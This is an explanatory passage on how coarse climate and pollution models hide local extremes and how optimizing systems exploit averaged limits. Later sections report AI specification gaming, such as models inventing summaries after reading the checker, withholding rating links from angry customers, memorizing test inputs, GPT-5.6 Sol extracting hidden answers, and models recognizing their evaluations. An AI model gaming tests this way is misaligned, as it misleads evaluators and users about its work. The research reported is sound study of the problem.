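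A modeller can write an equation for the missing term, but that equation contains averages of products of three deviations, and the equation for those contains averages of products of four. There are always more unknowns than equations, which is called the *closure problem*. A parameterization closes the equations by estimating the unknown terms from known ones.

### Rain from uneven clouds

Cloud droplets merge into raindrops much faster where a cloud is dense. Khairoutdinov and Kogan (2000), in *A new cloud physics parameterization in a large-eddy simulation model*, fitted a formula for this to a detailed simulation of marine stratocumulus, the low sheets of cloud that form over oceans. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Subgrid variations of the cloud water and droplet number concentration*, give it as

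rate of rain formation = 1,350 × *q*^2.47 × *N*^−1.79

where *q* is now the cloud water in kilograms per kilogram of air and *N* is the number of droplets per cubic centimetre. The exponent 2.47 comes from a least-squares fit to one type of cloud, so it is an empirical number and not a law of physics.

If all the water in a cell is in half of it, that half holds twice the cell's average, so rain forms there 2^2.47 = 5.5 times as fast as the formula predicts from the average. Averaged over the whole cell, the true rate is half of that, or 2.8 times the prediction. If the water is in a tenth of the cell, the true rate is about 30 times the prediction (10^1.47).

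Most models avoid the crudest version of this error because they start from the average inside the cloud, not the average of the whole cell. But water is uneven within clouds too, and Jensen's inequality still makes the estimate too low. Modellers correct it by multiplying by an *enhancement factor*, the true average rate divided by the rate at the average. The size of the factor depends on how unevenly the water is spread. With Zhang and colleagues' formulas for two common distributions, it comes to:

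| Standard deviation of cloud water | Factor for a gamma distribution | Factor for a lognormal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Half the mean | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Equal to the mean | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Twice the mean | 13 | 19 |

A scheme in the widely used Community Atmosphere Model sets the factor to 3.2 everywhere, a value based on observations of broken stratocumulus. Zhang and colleagues used ten years of satellite data to show that no constant is adequate. The factor rises from regions of stratocumulus to regions of cumulus, the separate heaped clouds, and it also depends on how unevenly the droplets are spread. Correcting for water and droplets separately and multiplying the two factors overstates the rain, because places with more water usually also have more droplets.

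Some models calculate the correction. *CLUBB-SILHS* (2017) describes one that assumes a distribution of conditions within each cell and averages the rain formula over it, either exactly or by random sampling. The result is only as accurate as the assumed distribution. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a model with CLUBB overestimated the correction in regions of trade-wind cumulus and rained out nearly all the water, leaving "empty clouds".

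Even an accurate factor corrects only the cell's total. Zhang and colleagues compare a gamma and a lognormal distribution with the same mean and variance, and find almost identical total rates of rain formation, but the densest patches of cloud contribute more in the lognormal case. A verifier with the right total could therefore be wrong about the heaviest local downpour.

### Deterministic, stochastic and learned formulas

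A *deterministic* parameterization always gives the same result for the same cell averages. Many different fine-scale states share those averages, so at best it can predict their typical effect. *Machine Learning for Stochastic Parametrisation* (2024) describes a comparison with a kilometre-scale simulation in which the deterministic model captured the mean effect but missed substantial variation around it. Any extremes it produces come from changes in the cell averages, not from variation inside the cell.

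A *stochastic* parameterization adds a random element, so repeated runs give a range of outcomes. A common method multiplies the deterministic result by a random number that changes gradually across space and time. *Constraining stochastic parametrisation schemes using high-resolution simulations* (Christensen, 2019) found support for the multiplication and the gradual change, but weaker evidence for applying the same random number at every height and to every process. It also found that the random numbers should be positively skewed, with occasional large increases, so a symmetric distribution would make heavy events too rare.

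Adding randomness does not guarantee realistic extremes. *Effects of Stochastic Parametrization on Extreme Value Statistics* (2019) tested two stochastic schemes in a very simple atmospheric model and found that good performance on typical events did not ensure good performance on rare ones. The newer scheme was better for extremes of some quantities but not others, and the paper could not explain why.

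A *machine-learned* parameterization replaces the formula with a neural network trained on a finer simulation. Training usually minimises the average squared error, which is lowest when the network predicts the mean outcome for each input, so even an accurate scheme of this kind has the same weakness as a deterministic formula. Developers can add more extreme examples to the training data, but only to a limited extent. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) added 2 million extreme samples to 23 million ordinary ones, and found that too many made the network predict extremes unrealistically often and destabilised the climate model.

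### What finer models show about heat and rain

Brunner, Poschlod and colleagues (2025), in *A global perspective on the spatial representation of climate extremes*, measured how much detail is lost in a coarse grid cell. They used 29 simulated years from two global models, ICON and IFS, with cells about 13 km wide, and averaged groups of 64 cells to make cells about 100 km wide. For each model, the fine and coarse versions come from the same run, so every difference between them is due to averaging.

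The temperature on the hottest day of the year differed most along coasts, in mountains and near large rivers. A coarse cell on the coast averages hot land with cooler sea:

| City | Fine cell compared with coarse cell on the year's hottest day |
|---|---|
| Karachi | More than 10 °C hotter in some years in IFS |
| Mumbai | Up to 5 °C hotter in both models |
| Chennai | Less than 4 °C hotter in ICON, up to 6 °C in IFS |
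| Kathmandu | Cooler, because its coarse cell includes lowlands to the south |

*The added value of global km-scale simulations for representing heat extremes* (Županić, Brunner and Sillmann, 2026) reports a similar gap of 8.2 °C between central Athens and a coarse cell at the peak of the 2021 heatwave.

Brunner and colleagues estimated the hourly rainfall total that each place exceeds about once in ten years. Within single coarse cells, the standard deviation of this total exceeded 10 mm in parts of central Europe and the Mediterranean, and 20 mm in parts of the tropics. These figures come from ICON, a model with no parameterization for storm clouds. ICON produced heavier hourly extremes than IFS but lighter daily ones, so the estimates also depend on the choice of model.

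Finer models are also becoming practical to run. Saint-Martin and colleagues simulated 124 years of global climate with cells 2.6 km wide, using about 2% of the yearly computing budget of Météo-France, the French weather service. For six average quantities, including rainfall and temperature, the simulation's errors were among the smallest compared with those of 40 CMIP6 models. Because this is one run with sea temperatures taken from a coarser model, it cannot show the range of possible futures.

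It is much less clear whether finer models also predict different *changes* in extremes. Brunner and Fischer (2026), in *Do km-scale global models reshape our understanding of local changes*, compared two fine models, ICON and IFS, with the CMIP6 models and found no robust evidence of a consistent difference for daily extremes. IFS closely resembled the CMIP6 average in many cases. ICON showed a much wider range of local trends, but some were unrealistic, with extreme temperatures rising by more than 15 °C per degree of global warming. Both fine models, however, showed strong increases in extreme rain over a larger area than the CMIP6 models did. So although there is good evidence that coarse cells hide local heat, there is only weak evidence that they mispredict its trend.

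### Learned schemes that fail late

A learned scheme can look accurate on stored data and still crash the climate model that uses it. Each prediction alters the next state of the atmosphere, so small errors can push the model into conditions that the network never met in training. Sarauer and colleagues trained networks of the same size on different amounts of data and ran each inside ICON with 80 km cells:

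| Training samples | Share of variation explained on stored data | Time before the climate model became unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 67% | 5 days |
| 1 million | 69% | 4 months |
| 5 million | 72% | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 73% | 6 years |
| 20 million | 74% | At least 10 years |

The test on stored data barely distinguishes a network that fails within a week from one that lasts a decade. Runs crashed within days unless the scheme reset negative amounts of water to zero. To stay stable for ten years, the scheme also had to keep its predictions within the range of the training data. This limit took effect at fewer than 0.1% of grid points in a typical step, but it could suppress a real extreme that the training data did not contain.

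In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) built on a public competition with about 700 teams and trained 90 networks with six designs. Several designs ran stably in a very coarse climate model with 384 columns of air, so stability does not depend on one particular kind of network. But all the designs had very similar errors, including too little moisture in the tropical air.

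Unfamiliar climates are a harder test for a learned scheme. Sarauer and colleagues trained theirs on 12 simulated days of northern winter. After tuning, its mismatch with observations (zero is a perfect match) was 0.14 in January and 0.47 in July, compared with 0.14 and 0.21 for the classical formula. The researchers suspect that the network learned patterns specific to January, but they have not yet tested this by training on July data.

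Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, propose routinely testing learned schemes across seasons to see how well they might handle a changing climate. They trained up to 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall in the cooler season and tested them in the warmer one, then trained the same designs on 1979–1988 and tested them on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs that held up better across seasons also held up better across four decades of warming. Leading learned schemes got significantly worse under seasonal shifts, and many published studies include no such test. Passing the seasonal test is necessary but not sufficient evidence, because the warming so far is small compared with what a projection for 2100 has to cover.

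Ocean modellers must also estimate the effects of currents too small for their grids. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) warns that learned schemes may fail through sudden instability or through subtler errors that are difficult to diagnose. The subtler errors are worse for safety because operators are less likely to notice them than a crash.

### What modellers can bound and what they can only estimate

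Conservation laws give firm limits. Rain cannot remove more water than the air holds and receives, so a model that tracks water exactly bounds the total rainfall. The bound on local rain is very loose. If a cell averages 2 mm an hour, conservation alone allows all of that rain to fall on 1% of the cell at 200 mm an hour.

Enforcing a conservation law in the wrong place can also make a model less realistic. When Sarauer and colleagues made their scheme conserve water within each grid cell, the clouds moved to unrealistic heights. Rain falls from one cell into the one below, so the classical formula conserves water only over a whole column.

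Modellers estimate most other errors by comparing a parameterization with a finer *reference run*. This measures error only relative to that run, which has parameterizations of its own. Lin and colleagues point out that even kilometre-scale models only partly resolve storm clouds and still need formulas for turbulence and rain formation. The 5 km run that Sarauer and colleagues used for training calculated rain with the classical formula, so a network that copied it perfectly would reproduce the formula's errors.

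An *ensemble* is a set of runs with different starting conditions, parameters or models. Its spread gives an estimate of uncertainty but does not reveal errors that all the members share. The six designs in Lin and colleagues' study were all wrong about tropical moisture in the same direction, so an analyst who treated them as independent estimates would have been falsely reassured by their agreement.

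### Errors that cancel

Modellers *tune* a model by adjusting uncertain parameters until its output matches observations. Errors in two parameters can then cancel and produce a correct average. Modellers call these *compensating errors*. Suppose a town gets 1,000 mm of rain a year in 20 one-day storms of 50 mm each, but a model gives it 200 days of 5 mm. The model's annual total is correct, but if the town's drains can handle only 30 mm a day, the town has 20 floods a year that the model doesn't predict. Coarse models tend to err in this direction. Brunner and colleagues describe a known "drizzle bias", in which models produce too few dry days and too many days of light rain.

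Sarauer and colleagues tuned the classical version of their model by adjusting 17 parameters to match seven large-scale measures of cloud and radiation in each of two months of the year. With only 14 targets for 17 parameters, very different settings may fit about equally well. None of the targets was rainfall. Tuning the model with the learned scheme gave noticeably different values, which Sarauer and colleagues think partly offset excessive cloud in the tropical upper atmosphere without correcting its cause. The learned scheme needs two fewer tuning parameters, which leaves somewhat less room for errors to cancel each other.

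Errors that cancel can undermine a guarantee because they may respond differently to new conditions. A match with past averages shows only that they cancelled in the past. Modellers can reduce this risk by tuning to extremes as well as averages. *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Convective Parameters in an Idealized GCM* (2020) tuned a simplified climate model to the probability that daily rain exceeds a high threshold, along with average rain and humidity. But once modellers have tuned to a measure of extremes, a good match with it is no longer independent evidence. A reviewer should ask which observations the modellers left out of the tuning and how well the model matches those.

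### Attaching a distribution to the cell average

A limit on local harm can use a cell average only if the model also gives the distribution of local values for each average. Suppose an AI system operates a city's storm drains, and a neighbourhood floods when more than 30 mm of rain falls on it in an hour. The world model holds only the average rain over a 100 km cell, which never exceeds 15 mm. Judged by the average alone, the neighbourhood never floods. An analyst then uses a fine simulation to find how often the neighbourhood exceeded 30 mm at each level of the average:

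| Average rain in the cell | Hours a year | Chance that the neighbourhood floods | Expected floods a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 mm/h | 8,600 | 0.001% | 0.09 |
| 2–5 mm/h | 140 | 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 5–10 mm/h | 18 | 2% | 0.36 |
| Over 10 mm/h | 2 | 20% | 0.40 |

The neighbourhood can expect to flood for about one hour a year, and about three fifths of that risk comes from hours when the cell average is under 10 mm. The verifier can multiply the chance of flooding in each coarse state by the probability of that state. The flooding chances are estimates. A 29-year simulation would contain only about 58 hours in the last row, so the 20% could plausibly be anything from 12% to 33% even if those hours were independent, and a cautious specification would use 33%.

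Many applications instead need a *return level*, the amount that a place exceeds on average once in a given number of years. Brunner and colleagues produced theirs as follows:

1. They took the heaviest hour of rain in each of the 29 years at every fine grid cell.
2. They fitted a *generalized extreme value distribution* to those 29 numbers. It has a location *μ* for the typical yearly maximum, a scale *σ* for the spread, and a shape *ξ* that sets how heavy the tail is.
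3. They read off the level that the yearly maximum has a 10% chance of exceeding.

For a return period of *T* years, the level is

*μ* + (*σ*/*ξ*) × [(−ln(1 − 1/*T*))^(−*ξ*) − 1]

Short records make *ξ* very uncertain, so Brunner and colleagues restricted it to between 0 and 0.23. If *μ* is 20 mm and *σ* is 6 mm, that range matters little for a ten-year flood and a great deal for a rarer one:

| Shape *ξ* | 10-year level | 100-year level |
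|---|---|---|
| 0 (the formula's limiting value) | 34 mm | 48 mm |
| 0.1 | 35 mm | 55 mm |
| 0.23 | 38 mm | 69 mm |

Even a fine grid cell's value is an average over its area, so its return level may be too low for a single street. The Met Office (2023) offers projections with 2.2 km cells and considers them useful for studying local detail and hourly extremes, so they are a better starting point for urban flooding in the UK than a 13 km grid.

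For heat, an analyst can add a measured difference between local and coarse temperatures to the coarse prediction. Suppose a city's cooling plan fails above 42 °C, and its centre can be 8.2 °C hotter than the coarse cell, as in Athens. The limit on the coarse temperature is then 33.8 °C. The Athens figure comes from one heatwave, which is too little evidence for that margin. Brunner and colleagues calculated 29 yearly differences for each city, and an analyst with a similar record could use the largest. If the years are interchangeable, the next one has a 1 in 30 chance of exceeding that difference. Where two models disagree, as they do for Chennai, the analyst should use the higher figure unless she can explain why it is wrong.

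Years may no longer be interchangeable as the climate warms. *Investigating the Robustness of Extreme Precipitation Super-Resolution Across Climates* (2025) tests methods that estimate local rain extremes from coarse data. It calibrates them on a 2.2 km simulation of the present climate, then checks whether they still predict the local extremes when the simulation is repeated with the temperature and other conditions at its edges shifted to match a much warmer future. An author who relies on a distribution for decades ahead should run a test of this kind and state in the specification the range of climates in which the distribution held.

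## When optimization moves harm to where it is not measured

Past rainfall can support a bound on future floods because storms don't respond to the bound. But an AI system that decides where water, traffic or pollution goes does respond, because it searches for the plan that scores best under its specification and can sacrifice anything the specification doesn't constrain. A bound based on what is usually true of details the model leaves out may then fail, even though every past measurement supported it.

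### One hundred units and ten districts

Suppose a plant must release 100 units of gas a year across ten districts, and its specification limits the average to 10 units per district. People fall ill in any district that receives more than 20. Releasing a unit costs £5 in one district and £6 in each of the others.

| How the plant divides the gas | Average | Most in one district | Yearly cost | Chance that people fall ill |
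|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | £590 | None |
| Chance decides where each unit goes | 10 | Usually about 15 | About £590 | 0.8% |
| The cheapest plan | 10 | 100 | £500 | Certain |

Every plan that releases 100 units has an average of exactly 10, so the limit excludes none of them. A system that minimizes cost will put all 100 units in the cheap district, because moving a unit there from any other district saves £1 and leaves the average unchanged. It would do the same, and cause the same harm, if each move saved only a penny and the total saving were 90p. Yet an analyst who had watched the second plant for decades could reasonably conclude that an average of 10 is safe.

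The cheapest plan is extreme because every way of dividing the gas is a weighted average of ten *extreme points*, the plans that put everything in one district. If cost is proportional to the amount released, the cost of a mixed plan is the same weighted average of the ten extreme costs, so at least one extreme plan is as cheap as any mixture. Bulk discounts make the extreme plans even cheaper relative to mixed ones.

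Rising costs have the opposite effect. If each extra unit in a district costs 10p more than the one before, the cheapest plan puts 19 units in the cheap district and 9 in each of the others, and nobody falls ill. But if the cheap district's cost advantage grows from £1 to £2, it gets 28 units. A verifier can rely on rising costs only if it knows them accurately and they can't change.

#### Adding a cap for each district

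If the fix is a cap of 20 units per district and costs differ even slightly between districts, the cheapest plan fills the five cheapest districts to exactly 20 and sends nothing to the rest. Filling districts to the cap also makes an error in the cap more dangerous. If people fall ill above 18 units, the random process would cause illness in about one year in 20, but the optimized plan would cause it in five districts every year.

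The problem repeats on a smaller scale. A district with 20 streets and 20 units averages one unit per street, but the cap allows the plant to release all 20 on the cheapest street. With a cap for each street, the plant could still concentrate that street's release on one house. Each finer cap reduces the largest possible dose, but the author has to keep adding finer caps until the specification covers each person, or until physics evens out the remaining differences, as blood flow and conduction do for heat in a small cube of tissue.

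### Which bounds survive an optimizer

A bound on harm that covers the worst fine-grained state the system could bring about still holds under optimization, while one that covers only the usual state may fail.

| Bound | What it relies on | Does it hold if the system optimizes? |
|---|---|---|
| Markov's inequality for a mean | Nobody's exposure is below zero | Yes |
| Interval Markov chain | The intervals include the worst kind of state | Yes, unless the system can create a worse kind |
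| Peaking factor from last year's survey | Exposure keeps the same shape | No, if the system can redirect exposure |
| Merged state with a fixed mix | The members keep their usual shares | No, if the system can choose between members |
| Chance of a flood at each level of average rain | Local conditions keep the same relation to the average | Only for what the system cannot influence |

The last row applies to the system that operates a city's storm drains. The system cannot change where rain falls, so the distribution of local rain still holds, but it can decide which drains to open, so past records of where the water collected may no longer apply.

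### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general account of this problem. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a system an objective that includes only some of them. The person prefers more of each attribute, but all of them depend on the same limited resources. The system keeps changing the world to improve its objective.

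If the system reaches a final state, it will have reduced every omitted attribute to its minimum. Otherwise, it could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being equally, and the squares of the four values may add up to at most 100. The designer puts only revenue and engagement in the objective, because the other two are harder to measure. If all four start at 4, one possible course is:

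| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| After using spare resources | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| Objective at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, so a designer who watched only that number would see steady progress. But the total value rises at first and then falls below where it started.

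Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the total value must eventually fall below any level, however low, for every objective that omits an attribute. Any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result does not apply in several cases:

- **The trade never becomes a bad one.** If resources and value both simply added up, moving a unit from diversity to revenue would leave the total unchanged forever. The theorem needs something like diminishing returns, in which each further gain in revenue is worth less for the resources it uses.
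- **The omitted attribute cannot fall far.** In the example, the loss stops at 14.1, because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources under the sum of squares. The paper presents the example as meeting the theorem's conditions, but the theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources.
- **The attributes do not compete.** If fixing leaks also saves a plant money, a plant that pursues only profit will fix some of them.
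- **The system stops early.** The theorem concerns optimization that continues without limit. A system that stopped at the second stage of the example would leave everyone better off.

Safety specifications usually set limits instead of objectives, but the same argument applies. If a plant maximizes profit under a limit on the town's mean exposure, neither the objective nor the limit tracks each resident's exposure. The plant can therefore increase some residents' exposure to raise profit, as long as the mean stays within the limit.

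### Cleaner air on monitored days

Air monitoring provides evidence that real organizations respond to gaps in measurement. For many years, the EPA let many monitors record particles only one day in six, on dates it published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 such sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on the unmonitored days. The gap is small, about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends, but natural changes in air quality don't follow a six-day schedule.

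Other comparisons support his explanation. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When agencies retired 490 of the six-day monitors, the gap closed there.

After the monitors were retired, pollution rose on the dates that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had therefore mostly cut back on monitored days, without moving emissions to the remaining days. Residents were no worse off than they would have been with no monitor, but the monitor made their air look cleaner than it was. This evidence is less precise than the evidence for the gap itself, because the rise in pollution over all days was not statistically significant.

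The gap exceeded 7% when a county's particle level had been above the annual limit the previous month, and it almost vanished when the air had recently been clean. Natural variation would not depend on a legal limit. Zou also found that local governments were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings on monitored days. These warnings ask people to drive less and save energy, so they may lower the reading. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which usually run well below capacity and can easily postpone production.

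The EPA Office of Inspector General repeated the comparison for 2014 to 2020, using estimates that combine satellite, weather and monitor data. Fine-particle pollution was about 4% higher when daily monitors were offline. It was about 9% (0.6 µg/m³) higher when monitors that sample every third day were offline. The result for monitors that sample every sixth day was inconclusive.

A gap of that size can determine whether an area meets the annual limit of 9 µg/m³. If a monitor that runs one day in three averages 8.8 µg/m³ and the other two days average 9.4, the true mean is 9.2. The inspectors also examined 877 sites individually and found 173 where the air was worse on average when the monitor was offline. Accounting for the gap moved 31 of these (18%) from meeting the limit to exceeding it.

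The inspectors stress that their results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site". They did not exclude wildfire days, and their national comparison did not account for weather or season. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the inspectors.

The two studies also conflict. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3% at one-day-in-three sites, which was not statistically significant, while the inspectors found 9%. The years and data differ, and the inspectors' estimates rely partly on the monitors' own readings, which don't exist for offline days. That could have created part of the gap. Zou's 1.6% is more reliable because he tested it against places where nobody had a reason to respond.

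### AI systems that exploit their tests

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on a test or objective in a way that its designers did not intend. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings that allowed this. In one, a model had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty. The model could read the program that would check its work, which tested only whether each answer had the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and then invented a summary of the missing article.

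In another setting, a customer-service model had to give each customer a link to rate its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it withheld the link from angry customers than from friendly ones. This resembles what Zou found in air monitoring, because the average rating improves when unhappy customers don't give one.

All the leading models they tested, most of them released in 2025, gamed the specification in a majority of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. The researchers then varied the conditions:

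| Change | Effect on the rate of gaming |
|---|---|
| Training to reason by reinforcement learning (four pairs of open models) | 32% to 170% higher |
| High instead of low reasoning effort (six models) | Higher for all six, but within the margin of error for three |
| Permission to give up on an impossible task | Much lower for OpenAI and xAI models, unchanged or slightly higher for others |
| An instruction not to use the particular exploit | Lower for every model except one that already had a low rate |

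The first row is the best evidence that stronger optimization causes more gaming, because each pair compares a model before and after the training. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, possibly because much of the training used coding tasks. Some of the increase may come from greater ability, since the models sometimes made too little progress to cheat before the training.

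Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between what a test checks and what a user needs in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 programming projects, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. For a database, the visible tests checked grouping data and joining tables separately, and a hidden test did both in one query. The written specification required everything the hidden tests checked.

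The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, the pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how the agent searched for solutions. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which suggests that much of the gap comes from honest but incomplete work. In either case, a user who trusted the visible tests would overestimate how well the code worked.

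Gaming can also make it impossible to measure how capable a system is. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026, METR reported three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

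| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. It says it detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, but it does not publish the rate. In one example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The lowest and highest estimates come from the same runs but differ by a factor of more than 20, so a safety limit on a model's time horizon would depend heavily on the scoring rule.

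### Making hidden harm harder to exploit

#### Unpredictable sampling

If a regulator picks monitoring days at random and polluters can't find out which, the expected reading equals the true mean, whatever pattern of emissions the polluters choose. The EPA took a step in this direction in December 2024, when it stopped publishing its monitoring schedule and began giving it only to agencies that need it.

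Zou explains that truly random monitoring days are difficult to arrange because technicians have to visit many monitors to collect filters, so somebody, usually the local agency, has to plan the days in advance. If local governments help to lower the readings, as the pattern of warnings suggests, hiding the schedule from factories won't be enough. Measuring every day removes the choice of day, but the EPA estimated in 1993 that this would cost $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring one day in six.

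Even a daily monitor can miss high-pollution days. Agencies generally need valid readings for only 75% of scheduled days, so they could arrange maintenance for days when they expect bad air. The inspectors found no case of this, but noted that one EPA audit checked about 20 of an estimated 446,000 entries.

The equivalent for an AI system is a test that must also stay hidden from the system. GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

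#### Independent measurement

The satellite in Zou's study was useful because nobody had a reason to manage what it measured. It passed over at about 10:30 each morning and recorded an average over squares 10 km wide. If regulators began to enforce limits with it, a factory could move its emissions to the afternoon. An independent measurement therefore works best when its gaps differ from those of the official one and analysts compare the two regularly. A difference that grows as readings approach a limit is a strong warning. The EPA agreed to build a screening tool for fine particles by January 2026, after the inspectors recommended regular comparisons of this kind.

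For AI systems, an outside evaluator can provide the second measurement, but the system may recognize the evaluation. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. METR found it partly reassuring that the model cheated openly, since this suggests that developers would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

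#### Limits on the strength of optimization

A system can settle for a good plan instead of searching for the best one. One method, *quantilization*, starts with the plans that an ordinary process would produce and picks at random from, say, the cheapest tenth. Dangerous plans then become at most ten times as likely, because even if they all fall in the cheapest tenth, their share of it is only ten times their original share. In the district example, the chance of illness rises from 0.8% to at most 8%. The plant saves about £5.50 a year on average, compared with £90 for the cheapest plan, so the method gives up most of the benefit, and 8% may still be too high. It also needs an ordinary process that is already safe.

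Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest limiting how far the system can change the world before people update its objective. They prove that each step increases total value if the steps are small enough, the system wastes no resources, and the objective contains the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the content example, the designer would switch to diversity and well-being once revenue and engagement had risen relative to them. But this requires people to observe every attribute, including those they left out because they were hard to measure. An alternative is to forbid the system from changing omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in a suitable objective is then a real gain, but they acknowledge that this is difficult to enforce for a large and unknown set of attributes.

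The experiments suggest that developers should look at training before they restrict a model's use. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of gaming much more consistently than extra reasoning did, and the two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it. When Zhao and colleagues gave their agents more search steps, the gap between visible and hidden tests did not disappear, and in several setups the worst gaps grew.

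#### Specifications that the system can fully satisfy

If nobody can meet a specification honestly, the only way to score well is to exploit it, as with the empty file in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' test. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of gaming in that setting fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. Permission to give up worked less well in the two coding settings, where one of the tests required a wrong answer.

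An author should therefore check that at least one acceptable plan meets every limit at a tolerable cost, and give the system a safe way to report failure. For the plant, this could mean letting the system store gas when it can't stay within the caps.

Even when a good plan meets the specification, a system can choose a bad plan that also meets it. For every project, Zhao and colleagues supplied a solution that passed all the visible and hidden tests, so an honest solution was always possible, but the agents still failed many of the hidden tests. Likewise, in the district example, equal shares satisfy the limit on the average at a cost of £590, but so does releasing everything in one district. Only a limit that excludes the second plan protects the people who live there.

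## Choosing between a finer model, a larger margin and more measurement

Once an analyst knows that a variable can hide harm, she can make the model finer, lower the limit to leave a larger margin, or measure what the model leaves out. The right choice depends on what makes the worst fine state so bad:

1. She takes the worst fine state that the limit allows and asks what would bring it about.
2. If a modeller can represent the cause, she refines the model there. For the household boilers, adding a "cracked" state narrowed the predicted share of leaks from 0–65% to 6.5–12.4%.
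3. If nobody can model the cause, she asks whether physics limits how far the worst value can rise above the modelled one. If it does, she adds a margin, as reactor designers do with peaking factors.
4. If neither works, people have to measure the harm directly.
5. If they can't measure it either, the developer has to remove the source of the harm or state that the guarantee excludes it.

Measurement comes last because it covers only what has happened, whereas a sound model or a physical limit also covers situations that have never occurred. A survey of past conditions doesn't count as a physical limit if the system can change those conditions.

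| | Finer model | Larger margin | More measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Detailed data, and about eight times the computing when cells on a map halve in width | Lost output for as long as the system runs | Staff and instruments for as long as the system runs |
| Difficulty of the proof | Much harder, because the number of states multiplies | Little harder, but somebody has to justify the assumed peak | No proof, only a statistical limit with a confidence level |
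| Sign of failure | The answer still changes at the next resolution | A local reading exceeds the assumed peak | Complaints or independent readings disagree with the sample |

Most guarantees will need a combination of these methods. For the town, a modeller could represent each district, allow a margin for differences between homes in the same district, and survey some homes to check that margin.

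### Whether finer detail changes the answer

A model is worth making finer only if that changes the quantity that the specification limits. *Effect of Model Spatial Resolution on Estimates of Fine Particulate Matter Exposure*, by Paolella, Tessum and colleagues, explains that a coarse grid in an air pollution model may underestimate both people's exposure and the differences between demographic groups if pollution is worst where many people live. In *EASIUR-HR*, a measure of unequal exposure in New York more than tripled for every racial and ethnic group as the cells shrank from 36 km to 300 m. It hardly changed below 1 km, so cells much smaller than that would add computation without improving this measure. But the measure averages over large groups, so it could stay the same while estimates for single streets changed.

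*Spatial resolution of exposure to particulate matter (PM2.5)* compares two maps of Germany, one with 2 km cells and one with 100 m cells. The finer map gave a higher burden of disease for all five health outcomes, but the maps came from different kinds of model, so resolution may not explain the whole difference. In *Neighborhood-Scale O3, NO2, and PM2.5 in Washington, D.C*, by contrast, going from 4 km to 1 km cells raised the estimate of residents' typical ozone exposure by only 0.5% to 1.5%. An analyst can find out which case applies by refining the map of one district before refining the whole town's.

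### Running a refinement study

A *refinement study* runs the same model at several resolutions to estimate the error due to the grid. The Journal of Fluids Engineering's *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy* requires authors to test flow simulations for this error. Its recommended method uses three grids, with cells preferably at least 1.3 times as wide on each grid as on the next finer one.

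Suppose a model of how gas spreads over the town gives these values for the most exposed resident:

| Cell width | Highest exposure |
|---|---|
| 400 m | 25 |
| 200 m | 41 |
| 100 m | 49 |

All three are below the injurious level of 50. The analyst then takes three steps:

1. She compares the changes. The first halving of the cells added 16 and the second added 8, so the change shrank by a factor of 2. The *observed order of accuracy*, *p*, is the power of 2 that gives this factor: *p* = ln(16/8) / ln 2 = 1.
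2. She extrapolates to a cell width of zero. If the changes keep halving, the next ones will be 4, 2, 1 and so on, which add up to 8. The formula for this is 49 + 8 / (2^*p* − 1) = 57.
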